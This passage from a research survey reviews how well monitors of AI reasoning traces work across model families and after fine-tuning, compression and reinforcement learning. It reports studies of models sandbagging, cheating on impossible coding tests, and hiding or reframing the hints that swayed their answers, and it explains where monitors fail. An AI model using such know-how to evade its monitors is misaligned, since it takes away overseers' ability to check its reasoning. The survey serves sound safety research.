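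d'Aliberti and Ribeiro repeated the analysis with a keyword detector, a GPT-based detector and a much stricter definition, under which the change must also improve accuracy on a problem that earlier versions of the model had failed. All three led to the same conclusion, that changes of mind are uncommon and generally don't help. This is weaker than agreement about individual traces. Two detectors could flag largely different traces and still both find that flagged traces are less accurate.

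In the combined detector, GPT-4o judges only the text that passes the keyword filter. If a model always marked changes in its reasoning with "hmm, that's off" and that phrase wasn't on the keyword list, the detector would record none of them, however accurate GPT-4o was. The low rates also fit the earlier finding that most backtracking only re-checks a single step.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much the disagreement can vary between generators. Young took 10,276 traces from 12 models in nine families, all from cases where the model had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint in the prompt. A keyword detector with 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", checked whether each trace mentioned the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer. A third method kept the keyword matches and had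 a panel of three other language models vote on the rest.

The overall rates were fairly close, at 74.4% for keywords, 82.6% for keywords plus the panel and 69.7% for Claude. Rates for individual models often differed much more, as these five show.

| Generator | Keywords | Keywords plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
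| QwQ-32B | 55.1% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |

The keyword rate is 29 points above Claude's for Qwen3.5-27B and 23 points below it for Nemotron-Nano-9B. The two rates are almost the same for QwQ-32B, so someone who had compared the methods only on that model might have trusted keyword search on all the others. The methods also rank the 12 models differently. Qwen3.5-27B is first by keywords and seventh by Claude's judgement, while OLMo-3.1-32B is ninth by keywords and third by Claude's judgement.

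Some of the gap comes from wording. The panel found mentions of the hint in a further 30% of Nemotron's traces, but in only 1% more of Qwen3.5-27B's, so the patterns seem to fit Qwen's phrasing much better than Nemotron's. But the methods also measure different things. When the hint was a professor's opinion, keywords matched 96.8% of traces, while Claude counted only 53.9%. A trace can repeat the professor's opinion without giving it as a reason, and a keyword search can't distinguish the two. The models also weren't all swayed by the same kinds of hint, which may account for part of the variation. Young doesn't treat any of the methods as correct, so the figures show that a keyword detector's results depend on which model wrote the trace, but not how often the detector is wrong.

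### Rewriting one model's traces in another's style

To separate wording from meaning directly, an experimenter would change how a trace is written and nothing else. With two generators, A and B, and a monitor trained on A, the test could go as follows:

1. Take labelled traces from A that the monitor hasn't seen, and have a language model rewrite them in B's style. The rewrite must keep every step, mistake and decision, and the labels stay the same.
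2. Rewrite the same traces in A's own style, to measure any harm done by rewriting itself.
3. Check that a style classifier attributes the first set to B, and that readers can still find the evidence for each label in both sets.
4. Run the monitor on both sets with its threshold fixed, and compare AUC as well as G-mean².

If the monitor did worse on the traces in B's style than on those in A's, the wording would be the cause. If it did equally well on both but badly on traces B actually wrote, the cause would be what B's traces contain or what they imply about B's behaviour.

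No published study seems to have run this test on a trained monitor, but the rewriting is feasible. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B rewrote Gemini's reasoning traces in its own style, with instructions to preserve the logic and the final answer. The rewritten traces were meant as training data, so no monitor read them. GPT-OSS-120B didn't follow the original instructions well and needed different wording, which is a reason to keep the third step.

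Two experiments come close to testing whether a monitor trained on one model's style works on another's, but neither tests it directly. Weakening the cues in the traces lowered OwlSight's average score with specific criteria from 69.6 to 63.5, and its sycophancy score from 74.7 to 34.0. In Mohammad and colleagues' tests, rewording or translating a trace rarely reversed a detector's verdict.

Deleting a single cue is simpler than rewriting the whole trace. The models in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, which had learned to write more informative traces, sometimes copied parts of their final answer into the trace, and a monitor might have been relying on those copies alone. Deleting the copied passages, with the labels unchanged, lowered the monitor's true-positive rate on a set of programming problems only from 37.4% to 35.6%. The rate for the model before that training was 1.4%, so the copies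 were not the main reason for the improvement. The same method could test whether a monitor depends on the word "wait", but not whether it depends on a style made up of hundreds of small habits.

Testing a probe would require running the rewritten text back through the generator to produce new activations, which may differ even if the meaning is unchanged. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) trained classifiers on activations and found signs that models represent their own reasoning differently from the same content in another style. Whether a probe is sensitive to that difference would need a separate test.

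The hardest part would be deciding what counts as style. Suppose A writes "wait", re-checks a sum and finds a mistake, while B rarely re-checks anything. Deleting the whole passage makes the trace sound more like B's but removes the evidence that A made a mistake. If the rewriter deletes only the word "wait", the evidence stays, but so does a re-check that B would seldom have written.

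## Evaluations of general-purpose models reading other models' reasoning

Prompted monitors in the OwlSight tests gained or lost tens of points on Kimi and GLM traces, even though prompted monitors aren't fitted to any family's traces. GPT-5.2 also flagged far too many cases when its threshold came from another subject. Some reasoning may be more familiar to a general-purpose model, since its developer has probably trained it on its own traces. Testing whether that matters requires a monitor that reads several families' traces and, ideally, monitors from several families that read the same traces.

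### OpenAI's evaluations

OpenAI built a set of evaluations that other groups have since run on models they chose. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 evaluations of three types.

| Type | What the researchers know | What the monitor looks for in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Adding something to the prompt, such as a hint, changes what the model does | Evidence that the addition mattered |
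| Process | A problem has only a few valid routes to its answer | The steps the model must have taken |
| Outcome-property | The output has a property that can be measured, such as cheating on a test | Signs of that property |

Monitors that read the traces did substantially better in almost every setting than those that saw only actions and answers. Models that thought for longer were easier to monitor. Larger and more capable models generally made better monitors, and reasoning models monitored better when they spent more effort on it. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of sycophancy.

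OpenAI also ran the evaluations on three models from other developers that gave access to their full reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which generated most of OwlSight's training traces. OpenAI charts their scores beside those of its own models, but concludes in the text only that most frontier reasoning models are "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so".

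### What a lower score could mean

If Kimi K2 Thinking scored lower than OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking with the same monitor, the difference could have several causes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* lists three levels at which monitoring can fail. The trace may lack the information, it may express the information in a way that is hard to follow, or the monitor may misjudge a clear trace. A flaw in the test could also produce the difference.

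A short trace is one reason to suspect that information is missing, because a model that writes less usually, but not always, reveals less. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared Google's Gemma with DiffusionGemma, a version that doesn't generate its text strictly from left to right. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter traces on all of the OpenAI evaluations in the study, but its monitorability was similar. A model can also leave out information of interest even when it has to reason in words. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found monitoring failures in four Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 models on tasks where the model needed its trace to reach the answer.

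The effect of the monitor's unfamiliarity with the prose is harder to isolate. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, point out that a trace needn't spell out what the monitor already knows. If a model doing long multiplication leaves out "2 × 2 = 4", a monitor that knows this can still follow. They don't discuss model families, but by the same reasoning a monitor may have an advantage on traces from its own family. Models with similar training are more likely to know the same things, so one can fill in steps the other leaves out.

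Running each monitor on each model's traces would test whether familiarity with a model's reasoning helps. If an OpenAI monitor beat a Kimi monitor on GPT-5's traces but lost to it on Kimi's, familiarity would be the likely reason. If both did worse on Kimi's traces, the cause would more likely be the traces or the test. In OpenAI's comparison of many monitors, all of them read traces from GPT-5 Thinking.

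*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) measured how well 12 models followed instructions about how to write their traces, such as to add something, leave something out or adopt a style. It then compared these results with the models' scores on six of OpenAI's evaluations. The relationship varied with the instruction and the evaluation, so control over style had no single effect on monitoring. The models also differ in many other ways, which makes any one of these correlations hard to interpret.

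### Problems with the tests themselves

An intervention evaluation can't show whether the hint changed the answer in any single run, because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model chooses B in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 80 of 100 with it. The hint accounts for about 60 of those 80 runs, or 75%, but nobody knows which ones. OpenAI therefore gives the monitor the maximum detection score if it flags at least 75% of the runs that ended in B.

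*Learning to Be Monitored* argues that a higher detection rate of this kind needn't mean better detection of the runs that the hint changed. In the example, a monitor could get a perfect score by flagging 60 runs, even if 20 of them would have ended in B without the hint and the hint changed only the other 40.

OpenAI's original method also counted chance differences as effects of the intervention. OpenAI ran each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, and kept every question on which the target behaviour was more common with the intervention, even by a single run. If an intervention has no effect, about half of the questions still pass that filter, and the monitor is penalised for not detecting an influence that doesn't exist.

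Guan and colleagues found that this had produced a false alarm about one of OpenAI's own training runs. The score for sandbagging seemed to fall late in training because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and the remaining cases were largely noise, not because the model had begun to hide its reasons. The revised method uses 60% of the runs to select questions with an effect of at least 1.96 standard errors, then calculates the score from the other 40%. From roughly step 600 onwards, fewer than a tenth of the sandbagging questions qualified, which was too few to report a score.

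A model from another developer could also look hard to monitor simply because it ignores hints. OpenAI's comparison with Claude, DeepSeek and Kimi predates the correction, and the corrected results that Guan and colleagues list cover only OpenAI's models.

The new filter still leaves each generator with its own set of questions, because a question counts only if the hint changed that generator's behaviour. If hints sway Kimi mainly on hard questions and GPT-5 mainly on easy ones, their scores come from tests of different difficulty. Comparing them only on questions that qualify for both would help, but might leave few questions.

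The other two types of evaluation could also favour some generators. Process evaluations need human experts to list the valid ways to reach an answer. If a generator clearly explains a correct method that isn't on the list, the monitor will look for the wrong steps and the evaluation will count a miss. This would most affect models that solve problems in unusual ways, such as Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, which writes Python solutions to mathematics problems.

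Some outcome-property evaluations use coding tasks with limits on length or running time that are meant to be impossible, so that a model can pass the tests only by cheating. The limits are a fraction of what a reference solution needs, but a reference solution isn't always the shortest or fastest possible, and a skilled model can sometimes meet the limit honestly. The solution is then wrongly labelled as cheating, and a monitor that correctly finds none is marked wrong. If the limit is absurdly tight, a model may openly treat it as a typo and change the test, which is cheating on some definitions and not on others. Stronger generators will find honest solutions more often, so their skill could make them seem less monitorable. If a generator never misbehaves, there is nothing to score, which happened with DiffusionGemma on the one outcome-property dataset that its evaluators could use.

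OpenAI found that its current monitors would have given warning of the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that trace monitoring can be useful in a real incident. But the agents all ran on OpenAI's own models, so the finding doesn't show how well the monitors would work on another family's traces.

### When a prompted monitor flags too much

In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one prompted monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, to read the reasoning of six models from two families. They added eight kinds of misleading cue to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and ethics. The cues included a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in metadata and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. They told the monitor to report any misbehaviour it could support with evidence.

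| Generator | Estimated misses (% of all cases) | Estimated false alarms (% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 1.2 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 2.8 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 3.6 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.3 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.5 | 58.7 |

(The DeepSeek models here are small ones that learned from R1's traces.)

Yang and colleagues estimated these figures rather than counting actual misses and false alarms. For misses, they multiplied the share of answers that the cue changed by the share of traces that the monitor didn't flag. For false alarms, they multiplied the share of answers that stayed the same by the share of traces flagged. This method assumes that flags are unrelated to whether the cue changed the answer, but a good monitor's flags should depend on that. Suppose the cue changes 25% of answers and a perfect monitor flags exactly those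 traces. The formulas give 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, for both misses and false alarms, though the monitor made no errors.

The table implies that the monitor flagged more than four fifths of every model's traces, since cues switched about 20–27% of answers to the cued option and the estimates for misses are low. Within each family, bigger models kept their original answers more often, which raises the estimate for false alarms even if the monitor flags every model equally often. The larger estimates for bigger models therefore don't show that their reasoning was harder for the monitor to read.

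Yang and colleagues' examples are better evidence that a prompted monitor can misread style. One model wrote "wait" and considered several possible reactions while working through a chemistry question, and the monitor reported "circular thinking". Another model found that the metadata contradicted its own analysis, concluded that the metadata might be wrong and kept its answer, but the monitor reported that the model had relied on the metadata. A model family that often reconsiders in writing could trigger more such false alarms, but the study doesn't measure this.

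Among monitors given the same instructions, GPT-4o-mini raised the most false alarms and GPT-5-nano missed the most misbehaviour, by the same estimates. Both are OpenAI models, so knowing a monitor's developer isn't enough to predict which kind of error it will be prone to.

Yang and colleagues proposed MoME to get more balanced verdicts. The monitor fills in a structured report with the type and severity of any misbehaviour, quotations from the trace, a rationale and a confidence score. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for this task, using reports that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano wrote on Qwen3-4B's traces. They selected 7,352 pairs in which one report on a trace was right and the other wrong, and trained the model to prefer the right ones. By their count, the trained monitor scored best on six of the eight kinds of cue. It did badly on the cue about unauthorised access, where its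 score on graduate-level science questions fell from 81.5 before training to 52.7 after.

Those scores combine the two estimates described above, so they have the same flaw. When a cue changes 25% of answers, a perfect monitor scores 81 and a monitor that never flags anything scores 86. So a higher score may only mean that the monitor flags less. MoME's results also aren't broken down by generator, and the trained monitor and the model that supplied its training traces are both Qwen3 models. The results give no evidence that the scheme works better across families than an ordinary prompt.

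### Answering from another model's trace

A model that can reach the right answer from another model's trace has presumably understood some of it. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Reasoning that Travels*. They took traces from three models (two Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B) and gave them to four weaker ones (two small Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and SmolLM3-3B). They cut each trace into ten parts and gave the receiver the first part, then the first two, and so on. In one condition the receiver had to answer at once, and in the other it could continue the reasoning first.

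When given the whole trace, receivers were nearly as accurate as the model that wrote it. Averaged over all 12 pairs and both conditions, the accuracy gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME (a mathematics competition), 0.46 on MMLU-Pro (a multiple-choice test) and 3.63 on ZebraLogic (a set of logic puzzles). Qwen3-0.6B, the weakest receiver, solves only 15.6% of the AIME problems on its own.

Much of the receivers' success on AIME came from copying answers stated in the trace. When receivers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the answer. As they saw more of the trace, their accuracy rose at nearly the same pace across model families, which makes sense if they only had to find a number. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the trace gave the answer, but receivers often already knew the material.

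Receivers that could continue the reasoning did more than copy the answer. On AIME, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before the answer appeared in the trace. Cheng and colleagues examined 494 such cases in which the receiver couldn't solve the problem without help. They used a language model to label what each partial trace had supplied, and its labels matched their own in 42 of 50 checks. By these labels, about half of the traces supplied a general approach, and nearly all the rest supplied concrete intermediate results. So even small models can use another model's unfinished reasoning when its style is unfamiliar.

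Model family may still affect how well reasoning transfers. *CoT-X* (2025) paired eight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models in all 64 combinations, with one model writing a trace and the other answering from a shortened version. On 7,501 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, transfer was most reliable within a family. It also worked across families when the method selected the most important parts of the trace and rewrote them as a short, coherent rationale. At the same length limit, this gave up to 40.5% higher accuracy than cutting the trace off.

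A preference for familiar prose could explain the advantage within families, but there are other possible explanations. The 64 pairings of eight models include eight in which a model reads its own trace, and these presumably count as transfer within a family. Most of DeepSeek's small R1 models are also built on Qwen bases, so the two families overlap. Models from one family may also do well together because they share medical knowledge.

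### Using a trace and judging it

Anwar and colleagues describe a monitor as having to predict the output from the trace and then judge that output. A receiver, which answers AIME problems from another model's trace, does something like only the first step, and the trace often contains the answer. A trace seldom contains the judgment a monitor has to make, such as "this is deceptive". A monitor looking for errors may even need to reject the conclusion that a receiver would adopt.

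Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize across Large Reasoning Models?*, come closer to isolating the effect of the argument because they used a language model to remove explicit statements of the answer from each trace. They then passed traces between five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 medical calculations and 100 general reasoning problems. The models agreed with one another more often when they shared a trace than when they had none or used their own, though the size of the effect varied between pairs of models.

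Models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. On the medical calculations, some traces from other models corrected a model's mistakes, while others changed a right answer to a wrong one. Reaching the same wrong answer as the model that wrote the trace counts as successful transfer for a receiver, but it would be a failure for a monitor, because the trace would have persuaded it to accept the error it was meant to catch.

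People may be open to the same kind of persuasion. Pal and colleagues asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate the traces for clarity, ease of following and confidence. The ratings were more closely related to how consistently a trace led different models to the same answer than to whether that answer was right.

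## Before-and-after studies of fine-tuning, compression and latent reasoning

Reasoning traces can become unfamiliar to a monitor even within one model family, because developers keep training existing models. Comparing a model before and after this training removes some of the differences that complicate comparisons between families, such as different base models.

If a monitor performs worse on the later traces, refitting it on them can roughly show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar form and how much from lost evidence. If refitting doesn't recover all of the drop, the remaining evidence may still be in the traces, but in a form too hard for that kind of monitor to extract.

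### Frozen and refitted probes

The studies closest to this comparison use probes instead of text monitors. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) fitted a probe to a base model and then tested it, unchanged, as the model went through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The frozen probe's score fell steadily from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint ended at 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. According to the paper, the recovered and unrecovered halves don't measure exactly how much information moved and how much disappeared.

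Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and refusals, and tested them after twelve kinds of update to two small models. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests when the models' weights were stored at lower precision, but in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning, depending on the method. Probes for personal data degraded most and probes for refusals least, even though some of the fine-tuning had targeted refusals, so training a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the monitor for it.

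Most of this damage came from changes in how the activations encoded the information, rather than from its loss. In a check on 42 cases, refitted probes regained a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, learning a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and giving the frozen probe the mapped activations. This method repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The definition of a repair was lenient (regaining half the loss, or an AUC above 0.70), but the probes for personal data and harmful requests returned almost exactly to their original scores.

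Duan's probes mostly use the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The loss was 0.08 in twelve tests on the model's responses, compared with 0.03 for prompts. Some probes keep working for much longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's task performance from early checkpoints of its initial training. One fitted at step 400,000 still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000.

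No published study appears to have tested a frozen, trained text monitor across checkpoints of one model. The probe results are a poor guide to how such a monitor would do, because fine-tuning can rearrange a model's activations while the English it writes stays much the same. A text monitor might therefore keep working for longer than a probe. Testing this would require scoring both the frozen monitor and a refitted one on labelled traces from each checkpoint. Existing studies of reasoning text mostly use prompted monitors or judges, so they mainly test whether the evidence a monitor needs is still in the text.

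### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Researchers had noticed that models often become easier to monitor early in reinforcement learning without being rewarded for it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tested how general this is. It trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics, code, science, instruction following or mixtures of these, rewarding only correct answers and proper format. The same prompted monitor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, read the traces throughout training, mostly looking for signs that a hint had changed the answer. The table gives the average gains in monitorability across both models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

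| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column somewhat overstates the benefit of training because it uses the best checkpoint in the period. If the scores are noisy, the best of several checkpoints will look like a gain even when nothing has changed. The gains are also averages and don't hold on every task. After training on science, Qwen3-4B became clearly harder to monitor on code and sandbagging.

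Training on instruction following raised monitorability even when it came after training on the other subjects. Models that had 600 steps of the other subjects and then 600 of instruction following peaked at 0.64 (Qwen3-4B) and 0.57 (the DeepSeek model). Without the second stage, the peaks were 0.54 and 0.42. The two-stage models had more training in total, but the small late gains in the table suggest that extra steps alone wouldn't explain the difference. Among models without instruction-following training, those that followed instructions better weren't more monitorable, so the training itself seems to matter more than the skill.

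Monitorability also varied with the difficulty of the training problems. The DeepSeek model averaged 0.39 when it was trained on easy mathematics problems, but only 0.21 when it was trained on hard ones. The paper suggests that a model which rarely succeeds gets too little reward to develop consistent ways of reasoning.

This fits the first mechanism it proposes, that reinforcement learning narrows the range of responses a model gives. On most tasks, checkpoints with less varied responses were easier to monitor. For the DeepSeek model on medical questions, the correlation between variety and monitorability was −0.82. The second proposed mechanism is attention. Monitorability was higher when the trace and the answer attended more to the prompt, but lower when the answer attended more to the trace.

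That second finding gives a reason for caution about the measure. The hint is in the prompt, so a model that attends closely to its prompt may mention the hint more often, even if the trace has little influence on the answer. The paper raises the possibility of a "false sense of monitorability". As a check, it tested whether changing the conclusion at the end of a trace also changed the answer. The results agreed well with the monitorability scores for Qwen3-4B but less consistently for the DeepSeek model. The evidence for both mechanisms also consists of correlations between checkpoints, and many things change together during training.

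Narrower reasoning could help or hurt a trained monitor. If the remaining patterns are common in its training data, monitoring gets easier. If reinforcement learning makes the model favor a pattern that was rare before, a frozen monitor may do worse while a prompted one does better.

### A change of style that keeps the evidence

Some training pressures change how a model writes without rewarding it for leaving out evidence. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model for passing tests and adds a bonus for reasoning entirely in capital letters. A model that plans to special-case the tests can still write "I'LL RETURN THE RIGHT ANSWER FOR THOSE THREE" and get the bonus.

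A bonus for very short traces can work differently from one for capital letters. A model can describe its work in capital letters and still earn the bonus, but a tight enough length limit may leave no room for that description. For example, a model keeping track of a long series of coin flips may have to abbreviate so heavily that a reader can't tell what it is tracking.

This argument is about the information in the trace, so it doesn't guarantee that every monitor will still work. A prompted language model can read capitals, but a TF-IDF classifier that treats "WAIT" and "wait" as different words would find almost no words it had seen in training. A fine-tuned language model is somewhere in between, because it converts capitals into different tokens but probably learned what they mean before it was trained as a monitor. Refitting either trained monitor would fix the problem. So if a prompted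 monitor does equally well before and after the monitored model's training, that is good evidence that the information survived, but only weak evidence that a frozen trained monitor would still work.

### Training models to be brief

Long traces are expensive, so developers have a strong reason to shorten them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps with a penalty on length and had GPT-5.6-Luna grade the traces from 0 to 4 on both coverage (whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and legibility (whether an unaided person could follow it). The final score is the geometric mean of the two grades (the square root of their product), so a complete but nearly unreadable trace, with grades of 4 and 1, scores 2.

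| Benchmark | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps | After repair | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 80% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 | 3.69 | 73% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 82% |

(The repaired scores follow from the published shares of the loss recovered, which were 56%, 24% and 42%.)

The paper describes the decline as a loss of coverage, which would mean that the traces leave out information. The drops are small, and completeness grades don't measure a monitor's detection rate. A trace could lose a third of a point for omitting either routine algebra that no safety monitor needs or the one sentence that reveals a plan to cheat.

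The repair is a second round of training that rewards traces that are informative about the output. For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. The reward compares an output's probability after its own trace with its average probability after all the traces for that prompt. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average is 0.3, and the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, divided by the length of the output. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because its own trace would contain no specific information about it. The method caps the reward for the most informative quarter of traces so that training concentrates on the rest.

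A model could exploit this reward by inventing a private code, so the method penalises changes in which outputs follow a given trace. The penalty limits concept shift, because a trace should still imply the same behaviour. It doesn't limit covariate shift, because the method is meant to make the model write different traces. A frozen monitor could therefore still perform poorly on the repaired model's unfamiliar traces, even though they contain more evidence.

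Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested detection directly. They used three methods to train Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B to be brief. The first cut off any response that exceeded a fixed limit, the second stated a target length in the prompt, and the third rewarded correct responses for being shorter than others to the same problem. They then prompted DeepSeek-V4-Flash to monitor the traces for signs that a cue had swayed the answer.

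Sycophancy stayed visible even when traces were up to 70% shorter. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original on a scale from 0 to 1. A model needs only one sentence to acknowledge what the user wants to hear. On medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favour one answer, most scores fell by 0.1 or less. But with the smallest target, 512 tokens, all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

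These losses were more closely related to how much training had shortened the traces, relative to the original model's, than to the length of the traces alone. Olmo3-7B with the smallest target wrote longer traces than one version of Qwen3-8B but scored 0.49, while the Qwen model scored 0.83. A developer therefore can't set one safe minimum length for every model.

The influence of the cue disappeared from the traces in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning it. The monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40% of responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion it had reached on clinical grounds, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". Such responses rose from 11% to 37%. Omitting the cue removes information that a monitor could use. The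 second pattern also hides the reason for the answer, but a trained monitor that had learned to flag any mention of colleagues would still catch it. Such a monitor would also flag traces in which the cue made no difference.

Training can also weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured how much a trace helps other models predict the generator's answers to related questions. After training, this benefit fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the generators had become less consistent. For instance, Olmo3-7B's diabetes predictions originally followed the patient's glucose level almost without exception. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, the model also predicted diabetes for about half of prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose, though its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as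 the main risk factor. Refitting a monitor can't remove this unpredictability, because the same trace may now precede either answer.

### Shortening traces by editing them

Yan and colleagues tested their trained monitor, OwlSight, on shortened versions of existing traces, rather than on traces from a model trained to write shorter ones. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to remove redundant explanation from each trace while keeping the answer and the essential steps. With its parameters and threshold unchanged, OwlSight's average G-mean² (times 100) fell from 69.6 to 65.5 with specific criteria and from 66.8 to 60.8 with broad ones.

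With specific criteria, much of the fall comes from sabotage, which drops from 83.9 to 72.3, and privacy, which drops from 76.0 to 68.5. Yan and colleagues suggest that the evidence for these concerns may depend on details of the reasoning. The editor was told to protect the logic of the solution, but a passing mention of someone's email address isn't part of that logic and could easily be cut.

With broad criteria, the pattern is stranger. The published breakdown covers ten of the eleven concerns, and their average falls only from 65.4 to 64.1. For the overall average to reach 60.8, the remaining concern, reasoning method, must have dropped from about 66 to about 28. By the same arithmetic, its score with specific criteria was about 69, slightly higher than before. If the published averages are right, the shortened traces still showed which method the model had used, and OwlSight failed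 to recognise it when the question was broad. That would be a failure of form. (Some of the "before" scores in the breakdown differ from those on the standard benchmark, so all these differences are approximate.)

Editing a model's reasoning is an easier test for a monitor than training the model to be brief. The generator has already acted, so its behaviour and the correct labels stay fixed, and the editor has no reason to hide anything. A model trained to be brief may behave differently, omit the cue that swayed it or present that cue as mere confirmation. However, editing also introduces another model's prose, which training wouldn't. OwlSight's modest losses therefore show that it can handle sparser text, but they don't predict how it would do on the models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained.

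### Traces that outsiders can't follow

Training could also make reasoning hard to read in ways other than shortening it. Jose (2025) reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that some reasoning models lapse into apparent nonsense. Sullivan and Koller (2026) reported in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that removing the nonsense made the models considerably less accurate, which suggested that they were using it.

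The result for DeepSeek's R1 has not replicated. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, using Jose's code but a different hosting company. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded how illegible the traces were.

| Host | Mean illegibility | Traces graded 7 or higher | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
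| Targon (original experiment) | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The model was also more accurate on the second host, especially on questions where the original traces had been gibberish. The most likely explanation is that the first host was running R1 incorrectly. Jose replied that the repeat was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but he still thought the models got some use out of illegible reasoning. The post also says that, in nostalgebraist's experience, OpenAI's o3 does drift into strange phrases on such questions, for reasons unrelated to the host.

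This also affects transfer experiments, because researchers often get traces from open models through outside hosts. A monitor might seem to fail on a new model family when a faulty server caused the errors.

To look for drift under controlled conditions, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models (from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families) on school mathematics problems, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation of written solutions, with five runs of each. Three other small models then predicted the trained model's submitted answer from a growing part of each trace, without the question.

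For Llama and Gemma, outsiders found traces from reinforcement learning harder to follow than traces from training on tidy solutions, even when the researchers compared checkpoints of similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how new the task was to each model. The Qwen base model could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, while the other two had to learn to solve them. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, only one of which could already do much of the task. We also can't tell from this comparison whether reinforcement learning made the traces harder to follow or imitating tidy solutions made them easier.

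More worrying for trained monitors, separate training runs seemed to drift in different directions. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning followed one another's traces less well than models trained by imitation did, even though all the runs for a model started from the same base and used the same problems. If this also holds for large models, a monitor fitted to one training run could fail on the next. But the models trained by imitation had all copied the same solutions, so they were bound to follow one another's traces fairly well.

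Sullivan and Koller also proved that imitation sets an upper limit on drift, that reinforcement learning on final answers does not, and that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach. The last result doesn't prove that readable traces must reduce performance, because their measure of drift covers the trace and the answer together, and they acknowledge that all the required drift could be in the answers. For example, a model that gives the right answer more reliably than people do has drifted by this measure, even if its reasoning is perfectly clear.

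Legibility also depends on the reader. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, argue for assessing reasoning models partly by how well weaker models can use their traces. Monitors are often weaker than the models they read, so they may be unable to follow a trace that a strong judge finds clear.

### Reasoning without words

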